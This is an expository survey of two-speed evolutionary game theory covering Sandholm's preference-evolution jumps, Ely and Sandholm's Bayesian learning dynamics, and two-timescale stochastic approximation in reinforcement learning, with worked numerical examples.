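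For equilibration games, Sandholm proves (Theorem 1) that the population follows exactly one path from any starting equilibrium, and that behaviour and the threshold both change continuously along it. (The initial density must be smooth, and a few people must have biases strong enough to choose A, or B, whatever others do.) The share choosing A approaches x*, the share at which the two actions are equally fit, and the threshold approaches zero. In the Hawk-Dove game, half the population ends up playing Hawk, and these are the people who like playing it. No bias dies out, because the pressure against the less fit action fades before it can eliminate any.

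### How a stable equilibrium can vanish

Equilibration games have only one equilibrium for each distribution of biases, so (E) determines what people do. A coordination game can have many. To choose among them, Sandholm considers what people would do if preferences stayed fixed and behaviour started slightly out of equilibrium. The threshold would then move toward I(F(θ)), the bias of the people who are currently indifferent, so it would return to an equilibrium if the density there is below 1/Λ(θ) and move away if the density is above. Sandholm therefore adds a third condition for coordination games, (C), which says that the population stays at its equilibrium as long as that equilibrium is stable. If the equilibrium vanishes, the threshold jumps to the next stable equilibrium in the direction it was already moving.

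A numerical example shows how a stable equilibrium can vanish. In the coordination game that pays 1 for a match, let the density equal the bias between 0.2 and 0.8, so that a bias of 0.6 towards A is three times as common as a bias of 0.2. Above 0.8, the density falls in a straight line to zero at 1.05. People with biases above 0.2 then make up 40% of the population. The other 60% have biases below 0.2, and their distribution does not affect what follows. When 40% choose A, the threshold is 0.2 and behaviour is in a stable equilibrium.

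B is the fitter action, so the threshold rises. Anybody still above it has chosen A from the beginning, which means that selection has reduced the density of all those biases by the same factor, γ. For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, the equilibrium condition becomes

γ (0.42 − θ²/2) = (1 − θ)/2

where the left side is the share of people above the threshold and the right side is the share that would leave someone at the threshold indifferent. At the start γ = 1, and the equation has two solutions. One is θ = 0.2, where the population is. The other is θ = 0.8, an unstable equilibrium with 10% choosing A. As γ falls, the two solutions move toward each other. They meet at θ = 0.6 when γ has fallen to 5/6, and for any smaller γ there is no solution in this range. The next stable equilibrium is at a threshold of about 0.99, where 0.5% of the population choose A.

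| Time | Share choosing A | Threshold | Density at the threshold | Speed relative to the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 0.69 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 3.4 |
| 0.82 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.42 | 6.6 |
| 0.85 | 22.5% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 13 |
| 0.86 | 20%, then 0.5% | 0.6, then 0.99 | 0.50 | no limit |

The times assume replicator growth rates. In the standard model, the share would take 2.6 units of time to fall from 40% to 20% and would then keep falling gradually. In Sandholm's model, it takes 0.86 units, and then nearly a fifth of the population changes its behaviour at once. Preferences change much less. The share of people with a bias above 0.6 falls from 24% to 20% before the jump and does not change during it.

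Theorem 2 covers coordination games in general. Conditions (D), (E) and (C) again determine a single path. If the share choosing A starts below x*, it falls to zero. If it starts above x*, it rises to one, and if it starts exactly at x*, it stays there. The share ends up at the same values in the standard model. In a coordination game, a bias disappears if it is so strong that its holders would refuse the winning action even if everyone else chose it, whereas in an equilibration game every bias survives.

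The theorem also gives an exact test for jumps. The density at a bias changes before the threshold gets there, so the test uses the density that each bias will have when the threshold reaches it. Sandholm calculates this from the initial distribution alone. For a rising threshold it is

f*(θ) = f₀(θ) I⁻¹(θ) / F₀(θ)

where the subscript 0 marks initial values and I⁻¹(θ) is the share choosing A that would leave a person with bias θ indifferent. Behaviour changes smoothly if and only if f*(θ) stays below 1/Λ(θ) all the way from the starting threshold to the final one. In the example it reaches the critical value of 0.5 at θ = 0.6.

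Corollary 3 replaces this with two tests that are easier to apply. If the initial density is everywhere below the smallest value of 1/Λ, no jump occurs. A population with widely spread tastes therefore changes gradually, even in a coordination game. If another equilibrium initially lies farther from zero than the population's own, a jump is certain. In the example, the unstable equilibrium at 0.8 is such an equilibrium. One exists when many people like the declining action enough to choose it now, but not enough to keep choosing it once others have left.

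### Sudden revolutions

Sandholm took the idea that slight changes in preferences can overturn collective behaviour from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), Kuran argued that a regime most people privately hate can have wide public support, because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it openly. A minor shock may then start a bandwagon that brings the regime down. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the argument to the East European revolutions of 1989. By hiding their hostility to the regimes, people had misled one another, and themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising.

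In Kuran's model, the shift in preferences comes from outside the model. Sandholm suggests that selection might cause the shift, with behaviour gradually changing preferences until that behaviour is no longer an equilibrium. The mathematics is the same in both cases, since a small change in the distribution of preferences removes the equilibrium people were following.

The two stories differ, however, in whether people like what they abandon. In Sandholm's model, selection can make A collapse only when A is the less fit action. The threshold is then positive, so everyone who still chooses A privately likes it. In the example, the people who abandon A at the jump have likings between 0.6 and 0.99. They leave a practice they enjoy because too few others keep it up. This could describe a minority language that its last speakers love, but Kuran's hated regime is almost the reverse. If 90% publicly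 support a regime in the same game, anyone whose dislike of it is worth less than 0.8 also supports it publicly. Supporters are then fitter than opponents, and selection strengthens the regime.

Selection can bring down a practice that most people follow, but only if its followers already do worse than everybody else. If a match on B paid 4 and a match on A paid 1, A would be the less fit action whenever fewer than 80% chose it. A regime with 70% public support could then decline slowly before suddenly collapsing. Applying this account to Kuran's examples, Iran in 1978–79 and Eastern Europe in 1989, would require evidence that loyal citizens were faring worse than dissidents, which seems doubtful for regimes that punished dissent. An outside shock remains the more natural explanation for those cases.

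### Putting a limit on the speed of behaviour

Condition (E) lets a fifth of the population switch instantly, which no real population could do. Sandholm acknowledges in an appendix that an infinite relative speed may seem too extreme, and sketches a version of the model in which x cannot change faster than some maximum rate M. As long as people can stay in equilibrium without exceeding M, they do. When they can't, behaviour falls behind and changes at rate M until it reaches an equilibrium again, while selection continues.

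In the example, selection alone never moves the share choosing A faster than about 0.1 per unit of time. If M = 1, ten times that rate, behaviour leaves equilibrium slightly early, when 23% still choose A, and the share then takes 0.23 units of time to fall to 0.4%. If M = 10, behaviour leaves equilibrium at 20.3% and the fall takes 0.02 units. As M grows, the point of departure approaches 20%, the point of return approaches 0.5%, and the time between them approaches zero. Sandholm concludes that the original model is the limiting case of the capped one.

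The jump does not require behaviour to be infinitely fast. With a speed ratio of only ten to one, half the decline still happens in about a fifth of the total time. In an equilibration game, capping the speed of behaviour makes no difference unless the cap is very low, because preference evolution slows behaviour down.

The appendix is less reassuring about learning in general. Sandholm explains the limit with a diagram and a short argument rather than a formal study. The capped model also keeps people exactly in equilibrium whenever the required speed is below M. Real learners would lag slightly behind a moving equilibrium, like the fast variable in the two-equation example, and the lag would grow as the equilibrium sped up. They would probably leave it somewhat earlier than the capped model predicts. Whether they would track it at all depends on the learning rule, which neither version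 specifies.

### Stable behaviour with unstable preferences

In 1973 the game theorist John Harsanyi proposed an explanation of mixed strategies that does not require individuals to randomise. If each player's payoffs include a small private disturbance, almost everyone strictly prefers one action, and a population can split evenly between two actions because its members' payoffs differ. Harsanyi showed that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the disturbances become small.

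Sandholm noticed that biases play the same role as Harsanyi's disturbances, and asked whether a distribution of biases that supports a mixed equilibrium could survive selection. In equilibration games it can. In the coordination game that pays 1 for a match, if the threshold is zero, the actions are equally fit under any distribution in which half the population has a positive bias, so selection does not change the distribution.

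If the biases are small, their density near zero is high. For instance, if they are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the density is 5, far above the critical 0.5, and even a tiny change in behaviour moves the population away from the mixture. Larger biases can lower the density to 0.4. Behaviour is then stable, since the population returns to an even split if a few people change action by mistake.

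The preferences are still not stable. Suppose a few deaths and births reduce the share of people with a positive bias from 50% to 49.9%. Behaviour readjusts until 49.5% choose A, with a threshold of 0.01. B is now slightly fitter, so selection favours the people who choose it, and by Theorem 2 the share choosing A keeps falling to zero. In a two-speed model, a stable state has to withstand changes in both behaviour and preferences. This one withstands small shocks to behaviour, so it would look stable over a short time, but a small change in preferences destroys it.

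### When people can observe something about their partners

Alex Possajennikov studied the two speeds in populations where people meet in pairs and may know each other's preferences. In the first version, *Two-speed evolution of strategies and preferences in symmetric games* (2002), people learn equilibrium strategies before evolution changes the distribution of preferences. Like Dekel and colleagues, Possajennikov found in the published article of the same name (2004) that outcomes are efficient when preferences are known and are Nash equilibria when they are not. This agreement suggests that the type of outcome depends on what people can see. Sandholm had added an account of how a population would move between such outcomes, which the agreement does not explain.

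Norman took up the dynamic problem for people who can partly observe each other's preferences. In the 2004 paper, two people play a symmetric game with two actions. Each has a bias, knows how common every bias is, and receives a slightly noisy signal of both players' biases. Norman uses the theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, to show that the noise solves the problem of multiple equilibria.

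The argument works by contagion. Some people have a bias so strong that they choose action 1 whatever their partner does. Someone with a slightly weaker bias knows that her partner might be such a person, and this small chance is enough to make her choose action 1 too. People with slightly weaker biases than hers expect this and also choose action 1, and the same reasoning extends step by step to still weaker biases. A similar chain runs in the other direction from the people who always choose action 2. When the signals are accurate enough, the two chains meet, leaving only one outcome for each pair of biases.

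That outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. Suppose a pair earns 2 each if both choose action 1, 1 each if both choose action 2, and nothing otherwise. Two players with a bias of −1 toward action 1 would each lose 1 by deviating when both choose action 1, and 2 by deviating when both choose action 2. Since 1 × 1 is less than 2 × 2, they choose action 2 and earn 1 each. If one of them meets a newcomer with a bias of 0.2, the newcomer would lose 2.2 by deviating from action 1 and 0.8 by deviating from action 2. The products are now 2.2 × 1 = 2.2 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so both choose action 1 and earn 2 each, and the newcomer's preferences therefore spread.

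Norman proves that in coordination games the set of biases that leads to the better equilibrium is stable under the replicator dynamic and attracts populations near it, while the set that leads to the worse one is not stable. In Sandholm's coordination games the population can end up at either equilibrium, depending on where it starts. The results differ because the players have different information. Sandholm's players respond to the whole population, so a few newcomers who prefer the better action have nobody to coordinate with. In Norman's model such newcomers can coordinate with whoever they meet.

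The result extends to some prisoner's dilemmas. If a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, a moderate bias toward cooperation turns the game into a coordination game. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3.5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Two people with a bias of 0.8 cooperate with each other and defect against anyone unbiased, so cooperation can last. It cannot last if a defector earns 5 against a cooperator instead of 3.5, because a person then needs a bias of more than 2 to cooperate with a cooperator, and anyone with a bias above 1 already cooperates with defectors.

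Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, generalised the approach by assuming that some mechanism picks one outcome for every profile of preferences, which makes the replicator dynamic on preferences well defined. The paper uses global games as an illustration. As in the static theory, an equilibrium that is both strict and efficient is stable. However, a stable outcome is no longer efficient in general, and whether it must be depends on the mechanism that selects the equilibrium. This dependence does not appear in static tests. Two populations with the same preferences and the same fitness can evolve differently if their members select equilibria in different ways.

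### When behaviour itself changes preferences

In all these models, preferences change because some earn more fitness than others. Kuran and Sandholm's *Cultural Integration and Its Discontents* (2008) keeps the two speeds but replaces selection with socialisation and self-persuasion. Children's tastes drift toward what their parents do, and adults come to like what they have been doing. Actions and preferences can take any value on a line, which might represent diet, effort at work, or contributions to public goods.

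A person with ideal π who chooses x and meets someone who chooses x′ gets

−w(x − x′)² − (x − π)²

The weight w measures how much the community cares about conformity. In the only equilibrium, each person chooses a weighted average of her own ideal and the community's average ideal, π̄:

x = (π + wπ̄)/(1 + w)

Her ideal then moves toward her behaviour at a rate equal to the gap between them. Kuran and Sandholm solve for the whole path:

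π(t) = π̄ + (π(0) − π̄) e^(−wt/(1 + w))

With w = 3 and an average ideal of 4, a person whose ideal is 8 chooses 5. After two units of time, her ideal has fallen to about 4.9. The average ideal stays at 4, and everyone's ideal and choice eventually converge to it.

People in this model want to coordinate, as they do in Sandholm's, but behaviour never jumps. If the average action rises by 1, each person raises her own by w/(1 + w), which is less than 1 however much she values conformity. Each round of adjustment is therefore smaller than the last, so there is only one equilibrium and it can't vanish. When people have only two actions, those near the threshold must switch completely or not at all, and if enough of them switch, they can set off a cascade. A model with a continuous range of actions may therefore miss sudden changes that happen when people must choose between two.

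The case for very fast behaviour is also weaker here, because self-persuasion can happen within a person's life. Kuran and Sandholm cite an experiment in which agreeing to display a tiny public-service slogan made people far more willing to put up a large, ugly billboard. But their conclusion does not depend on a wide gap between the speeds. Suppose behaviour moves toward its equilibrium value only as fast as ideals move toward behaviour. With w = 3, a person who starts in equilibrium still converges on the same average without overshooting it, although differences eventually shrink at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

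When two communities mix, their ideals converge on a compromise. Each community's influence on it grows with its size and shrinks the more it accommodates the other. If one community is nine times as large as the other and both accommodate equally, the smaller community has 10% of the influence. If the smaller community's members put only a quarter as much weight on matching outsiders as the majority does, its influence rises to 31%. Conformity within a community doesn't affect the compromise, because it only pulls members toward one another.

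The two communities converge completely only if no new people arrive. Suppose newcomers to the two communities have average ideals of 0 and 1, each community's average moves toward the other's at a rate of 0.1 times the difference, and both communities grow by 2% per unit of time. The averages then settle at about 0.45 and 0.55. Kuran and Sandholm infer that policies to integrate communities will erode the differences that multicultural policies aim to protect, unless immigration continues. The model supports that inference for traits on which people gain by matching each other. It doesn't explain how people come to value a custom because it sets them apart. The modeller can represent such people only by assigning them a low or negative weight on matching outsiders.

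Preferences can also shift away from popular behaviour. *Cyclical behavior of evolutionary dynamics in coordination games with changing payoffs* (2021) describes a population that always gains from coordinating, but in which the more popular action slowly loses its appeal. Under the best-response dynamic, behaviour and preferences approach a closed loop, with the population leaving each action in turn as it becomes less attractive. Under the replicator dynamic, they spiral outward without limit. Under a noisy version of best response, they circle when the noise is small and settle down when it is large.

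## 2000 to 2007: Ely and Sandholm on learning among people with different preferences

In his 2001 model, Sandholm let preferences evolve but assumed that behaviour is always in equilibrium. Ely and Sandholm studied how people with different but fixed preferences learn, a process that this assumption leaves out.

In *Evolution with Diverse Preferences* (2000), Ely and Sandholm wrote that a full account of preference evolution needs dynamics that run at "two speeds at once". Sandholm had managed this only for games with two actions and for people who differ in their bias toward one of them. Ely and Sandholm supplied a general model of the fast part, in which behaviour adjusts, and left combining the two speeds to future research. In the 2005 article that grew out of this paper, they call this groundwork for preference evolution less important than another aim, bringing evolutionary methods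 to Bayesian games, in which each player's payoffs are private information.

### Describing behaviour preference by preference

The model has four ingredients:

- The preference distribution μ gives the share of the population with each payoff function π.
- A Bayesian strategy σ says how the people with each payoff function behave. If 30% of those with payoff function π choose A, then σ(π) puts 0.3 on A.
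- Aggregate behaviour E(σ) is the average of σ(π) over the whole population, or in other words the share of people choosing each action.
- The best response B(x) is the Bayesian strategy in which everyone chooses the action that is best by their own payoffs when the shares are x.

Behaviour then follows the Bayesian best-response dynamic:

σ′ = B(E(σ)) − σ

Ely and Sandholm apply the ordinary best-response dynamic to each preference separately. The population is at rest only in a Bayesian equilibrium, where everyone already plays a best response given their own payoffs.

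As in Sandholm's model, nobody sees anyone else's preferences, so the dynamic can support theories of hidden preferences, such as Ely and Yilankaya's, but not theories of visible ones.

For example, in the coordination game where a match gives a payoff of 1, A's payoff advantage is 2x − 1 when a share x of people choose it. If people's private tastes for A, which work like Sandholm's biases, are uniform between −2 and 2, then everyone with a positive taste prefers A when x = 0.5. When x = 0.51, A's advantage is 0.02, so the 0.5% of the population with tastes between −0.02 and 0 also prefer A.

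### One path from each starting point

Ely and Sandholm's proof that the dynamic has a unique solution requires that a small change in the shares cause only a small change in the best response. Whether it does depends on how one measures the change. If one measures it by the largest change within any preference group, moving x from 0.5 to 0.51 causes the greatest possible change, because people with a taste of −0.01 switch completely. An even smaller move has the same effect on people with weaker tastes.

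Ely and Sandholm instead use the average change across the population (the L¹ norm). By this measure, the change is small when 0.5% of people switch completely, and halving the move in x halves the change in the best response.

This works as long as few people are close to indifference. The condition holds, for example, if everyone shares one payoff function but has personal tastes with a bounded density. A sizeable group with identical preferences would break it, unless one action is always best for them. When the condition holds, there is exactly one path from each starting point.

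When everyone has the same preferences, there may be many. Ely and Sandholm illustrate this with a game that Josef Hofbauer constructed in 1995, in which the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Action 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Action 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If a third of the population plays each action, all three actions earn 2/3, so this is a Nash equilibrium. People who reconsider may then choose any action, and the best-response dynamic does not fix the proportions. If they choose all three equally often, the population stays where it is. If four fifths of them choose action 1 and one fifth choose action 3, the population moves toward another equilibrium with those shares. Actions 1 and 3 remain tied for best along the way, so at any moment the people reconsidering may start choosing only action 3. Action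 2 soon becomes as good as action 3, and the population can then return to equal shares along the line where actions 2 and 3 tie. If the switch to action 3 happens halfway to the other equilibrium, the whole loop takes about 1.2 units of time. The population can then stay at equal shares for any length of time before leaving again.

A slow equation for preferences could not use this fast process, because the population might either stay at the equilibrium or leave it. If preferences differ even slightly, almost nobody is indifferent at any given shares, so behaviour can move in only one direction.

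However, diversity does not guarantee that behaviour settles. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors with slightly diverse payoffs, the shares cycle. Ely and Sandholm prove that the full Bayesian strategy is then always at least as far from equilibrium as the shares are, so it does not settle either.

### Reducing the model to shares of actions

A Bayesian strategy can involve infinitely many preferences, which makes the dynamic hard to analyse directly. But people respond only to the shares x = E(σ), so averaging both sides of the equation gives an equation for the shares alone:

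x′ = E(B(x)) − x

In the example, a person chooses A if her taste is above 1 − 2x. With tastes uniform on [−2, 2], the share who prefer A is 1/4 + x/2, so

x′ = 1/4 − x/2

The population is at rest when x = 1/2, and this equilibrium is stable. If 60% choose A at first, the share falls to 53.7% after two units of time and keeps approaching 50%.

Now suppose tastes are uniform on [−1/2, 1/2]. As long as x is between 1/4 and 3/4, the share who prefer A is 2x − 1/2, so

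x′ = x − 1/2

An even split is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If 51% choose A at first, the share choosing A reaches 75% after 3.2 units of time. By then everyone prefers A, and the share keeps rising toward 100%.

The two populations have the same average taste, but the second has four times as many people close to indifference. If f is the density of tastes at the threshold, a small departure from equilibrium changes at the rate 2f − 1. It shrinks when f is below 1/2, the critical density in Sandholm's coordination game, and grows when f is above it. If tastes range only from −0.01 to 0.01, f is 50 and the departure grows at a rate of 99. The path is still unique, but a tiny error in measuring the shares could lead an observer to predict the opposite outcome.

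The separation of speeds is weakest when f is just below 1/2, because behaviour returns to equilibrium at the rate 1 − 2f. At a density of 0.48, this rate is only 1/25 of what it is with nobody near the threshold, and the equilibrium moves 25 times as fast in Sandholm's model. People therefore lag about 625 times as far behind it. However slow selection is, learners will fall out of equilibrium shortly before a jump.

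Ely and Sandholm prove that studying the shares is enough to find every stable equilibrium. Each equilibrium of the equation for shares corresponds to exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and one is stable if and only if the other is. This holds for three standard meanings of stability: nearby paths stay near the equilibrium, nearby paths converge to it, and all paths converge to it. The proof takes some work because the paths do not match one to one. Many Bayesian strategies produce the same shares, and all of them then follow the same path of shares.

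### Why selection needs more than the shares

The share of people choosing each action does not show who is choosing it. Ely and Sandholm give the example of an auction, where the distribution of bids alone does not show whether the people who value the item most are bidding the most. These shares are also not enough in models of preference evolution, because selection favours the preferences that lead people to the fittest actions.

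Suppose tastes are uniform on [−2.5, 1.5]. In equilibrium, the 25% of people with tastes above 0.5 choose A. If fitness is the game's payoff without the taste, they earn 0.25 from choosing A, while everyone else earns 0.75 from choosing B, so selection works against a strong liking for A.

In another population with the same tastes, 25% of the people with *each* taste choose A. The shares of actions are the same as before, but every preference has an average fitness of 0.625, so there is no selection among preferences. The shares of actions also stay constant, because as many people switch from A to B as from B to A.

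Behind the constant shares, people are sorting themselves by taste. Ely and Sandholm show that when the shares start at an equilibrium, the Bayesian strategy moves straight toward the matching Bayesian equilibrium:

σ(t) = e^(−t) σ(0) + (1 − e^(−t)) σ*

The fitness difference between people on either side of the threshold therefore grows from 0 to 0.32 after one unit of time, and to 0.497 after five. In a two-speed model, selection must be slow compared with this sorting as well as with changes in the shares, so steady shares are not evidence that behaviour has settled in the sense the model requires.

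### Small differences and mixed equilibria

Another model of learning in diverse populations appeared in 2000, in Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg's *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*. Their players use fictitious play, which means that they play a best response to the average of all past play. Ely and Sandholm show that this average, a, follows the equation for shares at a decreasing speed:

a′ = (E(B(a)) − a)/t

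Each new round has less effect on the average than the one before. If tastes are uniformly distributed on [−2, 2], the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it to a tenth requires a history 100 times as long. If preferences changed at a constant rate, however slow, they would eventually change faster than beliefs formed this way.

Ellison and Fudenberg asked when learning can lead a population to a mixed equilibrium. They built on Harsanyi's explanation of mixed strategies, known as purification, in which small differences in payoffs take the place of randomising. In games with two actions, their model gave the same answers as earlier models. Their main results are for games with three actions, where they found which equilibria are locally stable when people differ only slightly. They concluded that learning can sometimes justify mixed equilibria.

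In their 2000 paper, Ely and Sandholm proved that every symmetric equilibrium of a game has a stable version of this kind if one may choose the small differences. The method is to choose differences that leave nobody close to indifferent. In the coordination game, half the population might have tastes between 0.1 and 0.2 for A, and the other half equally strong tastes for B. If 53% choose A by accident, A's advantage is only 0.06, which is too small to change anyone's preference, so the population returns to an even split. It returns from any share between about 44.4% and 55.6%. If tastes were instead uniform from −0.2 to 0.2, the even split would be unstable.

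Small differences in taste can stabilise the even split in the coordination game, but they cannot destabilise the one in the Hawk-Dove game. In the Hawk-Dove game, each additional Hawk makes Hawk less attractive to everyone, so a small departure from the even split shrinks at the rate 1 + 2f, whatever the density.

Harsanyi showed that purified equilibria exist for any distribution of small disturbances, but Ely and Sandholm showed only that some distributions make them stable. For two-player games, Sandholm's *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (2007) gave simple sufficient conditions for a purified equilibrium to be stable and for it to be unstable under the Bayesian best-response dynamic. All these results assume fixed preferences. If preferences could evolve, selection would still destroy the even split in the coordination game, as Sandholm's 2001 model shows.

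### Learning rules that do not aggregate

The reduction to shares requires that people care only about how many others choose each action, and that the behaviour they are moving toward depends only on those numbers. Zusai (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, calls this a demanding restriction and compares it to having a single representative type of person. It excludes many plausible ways of learning, as well as games in which people care who else chooses an action.

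Suppose people switch actions at a rate equal to what they would gain. Half the population has a taste of 1 for A and the other half has a taste of −0.5. Half choose A, so A has no payoff advantage and only taste matters. If everyone is playing the action they like, nobody switches. If everyone is playing the action they dislike, people who like A switch to it at rate 1 and the others leave it at rate 0.5, so the share choosing A rises at a rate of 0.25. This share is the same in both cases but changes differently, so no equation in the share alone can describe how it changes. Under the best-response dynamic, the share would stay constant in both cases, because people reconsider equally often however much they stand to gain.

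Zusai therefore tracks the joint distribution of preferences and actions. This distribution follows a unique path if people respond continuously to payoffs and there is a limit on how often anyone switches actions. If people instead always choose the exact best response, Zusai needs a condition like Ely and Sandholm's, that a small change in behaviour alters the best response of only a few people.

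The strongest results concern potential games, in which one function, the potential, rises by exactly what a person gains when she switches actions. The example with tastes is such a game. Its potential is x² − x plus the total taste for A among the people who choose it, with the population's size set to 1. For a given x, the potential is highest when the people who like A most are the ones choosing it. With tastes uniform on [−2, 2], this maximum is x − x², which peaks at an even split. With tastes uniform on [−1/2, 1/2], it is (x² − x)/2, which is lowest at an even split and peaks when everyone chooses the same action.

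Zusai proves that a local maximum of the potential is stable under a broad class of learning rules, and that every stable isolated equilibrium is a local maximum. The rules may differ from person to person. In potential games, a theorist studying slow preferences can therefore identify the stable resting points of behaviour without knowing exactly how people learn. The theorist still needs the learning rule to work out how quickly people reach a resting point and, if there are several, which one they reach.

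### Learning with noise

Ely and Sandholm's uniqueness result depends on a smooth distribution of preferences. Mukherjee and Roy (2021), in *Regularized Bayesian best response learning in finite games*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, obtain uniqueness by smoothing each person's choice instead. Their players maximise expected payoff minus a penalty for relying too heavily on one action. With the most common penalty, based on Shannon entropy, a person for whom A is better by d (including her taste) chooses it with probability

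1/(1 + e^(−d/η))

where η is the amount of noise. If d = 0.2, she chooses A 55% of the time when η = 1, 88% when η = 0.1, and almost always when η = 0.01.

The path is then unique for any distribution of preferences, provided payoffs do not change too steeply with behaviour. This holds even when everyone has the same preferences, so a little noise would also rule out the loops in Hofbauer's game. With noise, however, the resting points only approximate equilibria of the original game. Mukherjee and Roy show that any limit of these points as the noise vanishes is a Bayesian equilibrium of that game.

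They also prove convergence in two classes of games. In potential games, paths approach the set of noisy equilibria. In games where an action becomes relatively less attractive as people switch to it, paths converge to the only noisy equilibrium. Both proofs assume that people with similar preferences start out behaving similarly, and that everyone plays each action with at least some minimum probability.

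Mukherjee and Roy do not model selection, but noise would change how it works. In Sandholm's model, mild and strong tastes are equally fit if they lead to the same action. With noise, they lead to it with different probabilities. In the population with tastes uniform on [−2.5, 1.5], noise of η = 0.25 leaves the equilibrium share choosing A at about 25%, but changes the fitness of each taste:

| Taste for A | Chance of choosing A, no noise | Fitness, no noise | Chance of choosing A, with noise | Fitness, with noise |
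|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Without noise, selection affects people with tastes of 0.6 and 1.5 equally, but affects those with tastes of 0.4 and 0.6 very differently. With noise, selection is strongest against people with the strongest liking for A and is nearly the same for everyone near the threshold.

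The form of the noise may matter even when the noise is very small. *On Perturbed Best Response Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Homogeneous and Bayesian Evolutionary Games* (Mukherjee, 2025) simulates competing producers with identical preferences in a market with a continuous range of equilibria. Under three different penalties, the producers start from the same behaviour but appear to approach different equilibria as the noise shrinks. Two populations with the same preferences could therefore face different selection pressures only because their members make different kinds of mistakes.

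## 1997 to 2020: learning algorithms with two speeds, and slow values in stochastic games

The people in Ely and Sandholm's models know how many others choose each action. A learning algorithm often has no information except its own rewards. Those rewards depend partly on chance, so the algorithm averages many of them. The weight it gives to each new reward determines how fast its estimates change, so a programmer can build a separation of speeds into the algorithm, whereas an economist has to assume one. In 1997 Vivek Borkar proved that the separation can work even when both the fast and the slow quantity are noisy. Researchers on learning in games have since used it in some algorithms where the players' value estimates change faster than their strategies, and in others where the estimates change more slowly.

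### Speed as a step size

Borkar's result extends stochastic approximation, a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951 for solving F(x) = 0 from noisy measurements of F. The method repeats the update

x ← x + α(F(x) + noise)

where α is the step size, which shrinks as the number of updates grows. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that x can reach the solution from any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. If F(x) = m − x and the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, x is simply the average of all the noisy measurements of m so far. In the long run x follows the equation x′ = F(x), with the running total of the step sizes playing the role of time.

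In *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997), Borkar gave two linked quantities different step sizes:

x ← x + α(F(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + β(G(x, y) + noise)

Both step sizes shrink and each sums to infinity, but β/α goes to zero, so y becomes slower and slower relative to x. The fast quantity must be able to settle. For every fixed y, the equation x′ = F(x, y) must lead from any starting point to a single resting point ξ(y), and a small change in y may move that point only a little. The theorem also assumes that F and G do not change too steeply and that x and y stay bounded. Then, with probability 1,

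x − ξ(y) → 0

and y follows the equation y′ = G(ξ(y), y) more and more closely. This is the same shortcut that Tikhonov's theorem justifies, now for a noisy process that moves in discrete steps.

If α = (c + 1)^−0.6 and β = (c + 1)^−0.9, where c is the number of updates so far, the ratio β/α is about 0.13 after 1,000 updates and 0.016 after a million. With step sizes of this form, both exponents must be above 0.5 for the squares to have a finite sum, and at most 1 for the steps themselves to have an infinite sum. The exponents therefore differ by less than 0.5, so the ratio always falls more slowly than 1/√c.

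In the two-equation example near the start, the fixed ratio of speeds always left a small gap between x and y. A shrinking ratio eventually removes this gap, but slowly. With the step sizes above and no noise, the gap falls from nearly 20% of y after 1,000 updates to 1.6% after a million.

An algorithm with two step sizes can also reach a solution that it would miss with only one, as Vidyasagar (2026) points out in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. One example is the pair of equations y′ = 2y − 3x and x′ = k(y − x). If x has already settled at y, the equation for y becomes y′ = −y, and both quantities approach zero. With k = 1, x and y move at comparable speeds and spiral outward. They converge only when k is above 2.

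Borkar had to assume that x and y stay bounded. Vidyasagar derives this from conditions on the two equations, and shows that the mean squared error after t updates falls faster than t^−η for any η below 1. The best earlier rate for the same algorithm was t^−2/3. The method does not work well when the equations have several solutions, as they do in many games. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumptions about noise and proves convergence with probability 1 when the noise is Markovian, meaning that each observation depends on the state the system was left in by the previous one. Learners who move between states face this kind of noise.

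### Fast values and slow strategies

A player can estimate what each action is worth by averaging the rewards it has brought her. In a game those rewards depend on what the other players do, so the average goes out of date as they learn. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, used Borkar's theorem to deal with this problem. Each player keeps a value estimate Q(a) for every action a, along with a mixed strategy π. After playing a and receiving a reward R, she makes two updates:

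Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

π ← π + β(S(Q) − π)

S(Q) is a smooth best response, like the noisy choices in Mukherjee and Roy's model. Because β/α goes to zero, strategies hardly change while the estimates adjust, so each Q(a) approaches the action's true expected reward against the others' current strategies. The strategies then follow a smooth version of the best-response dynamic, as if all the players knew the payoffs and could watch each other. But a player needs to see only her own rewards, and does not have to know that she is playing a game.

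Leslie and Collins prove that the strategies converge in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games, where all players receive the same reward. The limit is a Nash distribution, in which each player's strategy is a smooth best response to the others' strategies. Exact best responses would not work here because all the actions a player uses at a mixed Nash equilibrium have the same value, so her estimates don't determine the proportions in which she should play them.

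In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), Leslie and Collins dropped the separate strategy. A player plays S(Q), so her strategy changes as fast as her estimates do. To keep the estimates of rarely used actions from lagging, she divides the step size by the probability of the action she has just played. An action with a probability of 0.1 gets a tenth as many updates as one she always plays, but each update is ten times as large. Each player has only one learning speed, and the algorithm also converges in two-player zero-sum and partnership games.

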